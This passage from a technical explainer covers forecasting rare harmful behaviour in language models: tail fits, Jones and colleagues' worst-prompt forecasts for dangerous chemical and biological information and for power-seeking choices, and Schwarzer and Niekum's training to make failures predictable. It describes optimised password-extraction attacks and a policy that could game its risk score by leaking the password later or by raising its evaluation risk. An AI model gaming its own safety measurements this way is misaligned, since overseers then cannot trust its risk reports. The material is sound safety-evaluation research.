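Ahn and colleagues analyse a procedure that sets the threshold automatically. Roughly, it includes more and more of the top scores until the fitted shape differs from earlier fits by more than chance would explain. They then ask how many runs a fitted tail needs to match the accuracy of plain counting, such as an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

If the tester knows the family of the distribution, extrapolation needs far fewer runs than plain counting. For exponential scores with an unknown rate and a probability of one in a million, the bound is about 150,000 runs, compared with 1.1 billion for plain counting. If the tester knows only that the tail is roughly generalized Pareto, the saving can vanish. Even when the scores followed that distribution exactly, a widely used estimator needed more runs than plain counting for probabilities of about one in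 a million or higher. For another heavy-tailed distribution, the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was not within 10% of the truth after more than a billion runs, at any threshold tested. Plain counting reaches that accuracy with about 384 million runs.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that plain counting may be the most reliable choice for probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.01, where researchers often use extreme value theory. This is good advice when a team can do enough runs, though at p = 0.0001 it still takes millions of runs to get an error of 10%. The analysis covers power-law tails and one way of fitting them, so other estimators might do better. The comparison could also differ for a team that only needs the right order of magnitude.

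Their last example shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed family of distributions. For a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a bell curve puts the probability of a value above 16.3 at about four in a million. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data puts it about 1,000 times higher.

### CVaR from a fitted tail

A fitted tail also gives the average of the worst outcomes. For danger scores, where high values are bad, let v be the score that a fraction alpha of runs exceeds. If v is above the threshold u and ξ is below 1, the average score among those runs is

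v + (β + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ).

In the exponential example, β is 0.43. With an alpha of one in 100,000, v is 5 and the average is about 5.4. But if one input in 100,000 scores 8, those inputs make up almost all of the worst fraction, and the true average is about 8.

Reinforcement learning researchers already use tail fits to train policies. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, one group estimates the CVaR of a policy's total cost with a tail fit, another fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of the policy's action values, and a third keeps an extreme quantile of the cost within a limit. A rough estimate may be good enough for training, where it only has to favour safer policies, but deciding whether to deploy a policy requires a more accurate one.

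### Forecasting the most dangerous of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the straight-line tail to forecast the worst prompt that a language model will meet in deployment. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

1. For each evaluation prompt, measure f, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
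2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log f), which can take any value, so that the extended line always gives a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to one prompt in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

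For example, suppose that one prompt in a hundred has an f of at least one in a million, and one in a thousand has an f of at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of f has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2. The worst prompt in a million should then have an f of about 6.5%, even if none of the thousand evaluation prompts ever produced a harmful answer.

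They expect a straight line partly by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of search, so a larger n might act like more optimisation. Extreme value theory also makes the Gumbel case plausible, but it allows the other two shapes, so most of the support for the straight line has to come from experiments.

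In the main experiment, another language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to draw out information about making or using them. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. They ran a similar test with 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and measured how often a model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into typical multiplicative errors:

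| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest f | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts with f above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one target answer | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: highest f | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts with f above 0.5 | 11 | 13,000 |

The straight line was clearly better, as we would expect if we can learn little about extreme prompts from ordinary ones. The bell curves that Wu and Hilton fitted to logits also performed poorly.

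For the highest f, 72% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities and might not change a decision. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 to a factor of about 20 when the evaluation set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

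Most of these tests did not require generating any answers, because Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular sentence, or of a keyword within it, which can be calculated directly from a language model. But a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecasts of the highest f were then typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the probabilities were often large. At 100 answers per prompt, even an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 answers.

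Importance sampling can reduce that number, as it did in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Its forecasts of the worst risk among reworded requests were accurate, but they used 30% of the prompts to predict the other 70%, so they barely extrapolated.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set, always with prompts from the same source. They suggest that the line could extend to billions of prompts, since this is only a little further on a logarithmic scale, but no experiment so far has checked a forecast at that scale. A deployment of a billion prompts includes kinds of prompt that a smaller one would probably never contain.

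### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum mathematically derive the sources of error in these forecasts. One is *rank noise*. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-a-thousand score, but by luck it may be rarer or more common. There is an 18% chance that fewer than one prompt in 5,000 would score as high, and a 14% chance that more than one in 500 would. With ten scores, the usual way of assigning ranks also makes the line overshoot on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. A different way of assigning ranks can remove the average error, but the noise remains even if the tail is perfectly straight.

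Another part of the error comes from curvature. If the true tail is heavier than exponential, the line's forecast is too low, and if the tail is lighter, the forecast is too high. Fitting more of the top scores reduces the rank noise but can increase this bias, as with any choice of threshold.

The remaining part comes from rare kinds of input that the evaluation set lacks. If a share ε of inputs is of a more dangerous kind, the chance that M evaluation inputs contain none of them while N deployment inputs contain at least one is

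(1 − ε)^M × (1 − (1 − ε)^N).

For the inputs that score 8 in our example, with M = 10,000 and N = 1 million, this is 90%. Checking that the evaluation inputs resemble real ones overall doesn't help much. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart. In a deployment of a million inputs, moving two in a million to very high scores is enough to create such a gap.

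A tester can do more with an assumption about the tail itself. If real use produces each high score at most ten times as often as the evaluation distribution does, the tester can allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many inputs. In our exponential example, that raises the forecast from 6 to 7. But this assumption is about rare inputs the tester hasn't seen.

### Forecasts on real prompts

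Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The score depended on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They evaluated eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the median forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they cover only each model's worst size and are based on only 44 evaluation prompts, fewer than half as many as in the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used.

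The error can also go in the other direction. In a separate analysis with a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for a deployment ten times larger than the evaluation were on average too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. The average forecast was also too high for reply length and prompt toxicity, perhaps because these scores level off near an upper limit. A tester therefore can't correct every forecast with the same safety factor.

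### Training the policy to fail predictably

If scores on common inputs are poor predictors of scores on rare ones, fitting a better curve won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the policy instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set and adjust the policy's parameters to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

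The first test of this approach used a language model instructed never to reveal a secret password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in the training, the squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast of the leak probability went from being off by a factor of nearly 60 to less than 2. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk without regard to the forecast, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

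In a small grid world where a few layouts contain many traps, the special training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent only to earn a higher return cut it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction fitted to past forecasts raised these factors to 52 for the special training and 26 for the return training, so the special training still had some advantage. Squared errors exaggerate all of these gains, since factors of 14 and 60 mean that the error itself fell by factors of about four and eight.

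The evidence from real prompts is weaker. In the first runs on the toxic WildChat messages, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models' replies collapsed into little more than asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence. A version that changes the model as little as possible left ordinary replies intact and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts.

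### Does a trained policy still give trustworthy forecasts?

Forecasts can also become more accurate because the policy becomes more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training can raise the risk on the evaluation prompts until the forecast matches the risk of the worst deployment prompt. This happened when Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

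Their main safeguard blocks any adjustment that would raise the risk score of the input that produced it. With this safeguard, the same early procedure made the model much safer but the forecast worse. Drawing a new random split at every step and training for longer improved both safety and the forecast. The gentler version of the safeguard instead penalises a score only when it rises above its original value.

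Neither safeguard is a guarantee. The model uses the same parameters for every input, so an adjustment that lowers the risk on one can raise it on another. After the gentler training, each of the 40 held-out sets of toxic messages contained at least one prompt whose risk had gone up, in the worst case by a factor of ten. The highest risk still fell on average, but a developer has to measure that change separately from the forecast's accuracy.

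The policy might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. This suggests that the model had not simply learned to delay the leak, but by the rule of three, it only shows that the leak rate on those prompts is below about 0.04%. In the main experiment, training lowered the calculated first-token probability for the worst prompt to around 10^−41, which is far too small to confirm by sampling replies.

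The improvement didn't depend on the forecasting method. Squared errors were still between 153 and 632 times lower than before training when measured with five methods that training had never used, including a generalized Pareto fit. This makes it less likely that the policy had learned to exploit one particular forecasting method.

The main difficulty is still inputs that appear in neither training nor evaluation. The held-out tests used new passwords, layouts and messages, but always of the same kinds as in training. In one test, the evaluation set contained only the mildest type of prompt and the deployment set contained only the other types. Training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but it had used the same split between prompt types, so the developers had already anticipated the change. If nobody has collected the kind of input that scores 8 in our example, training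 can straighten the rest of the tail and the forecast for a million runs can still be 6.
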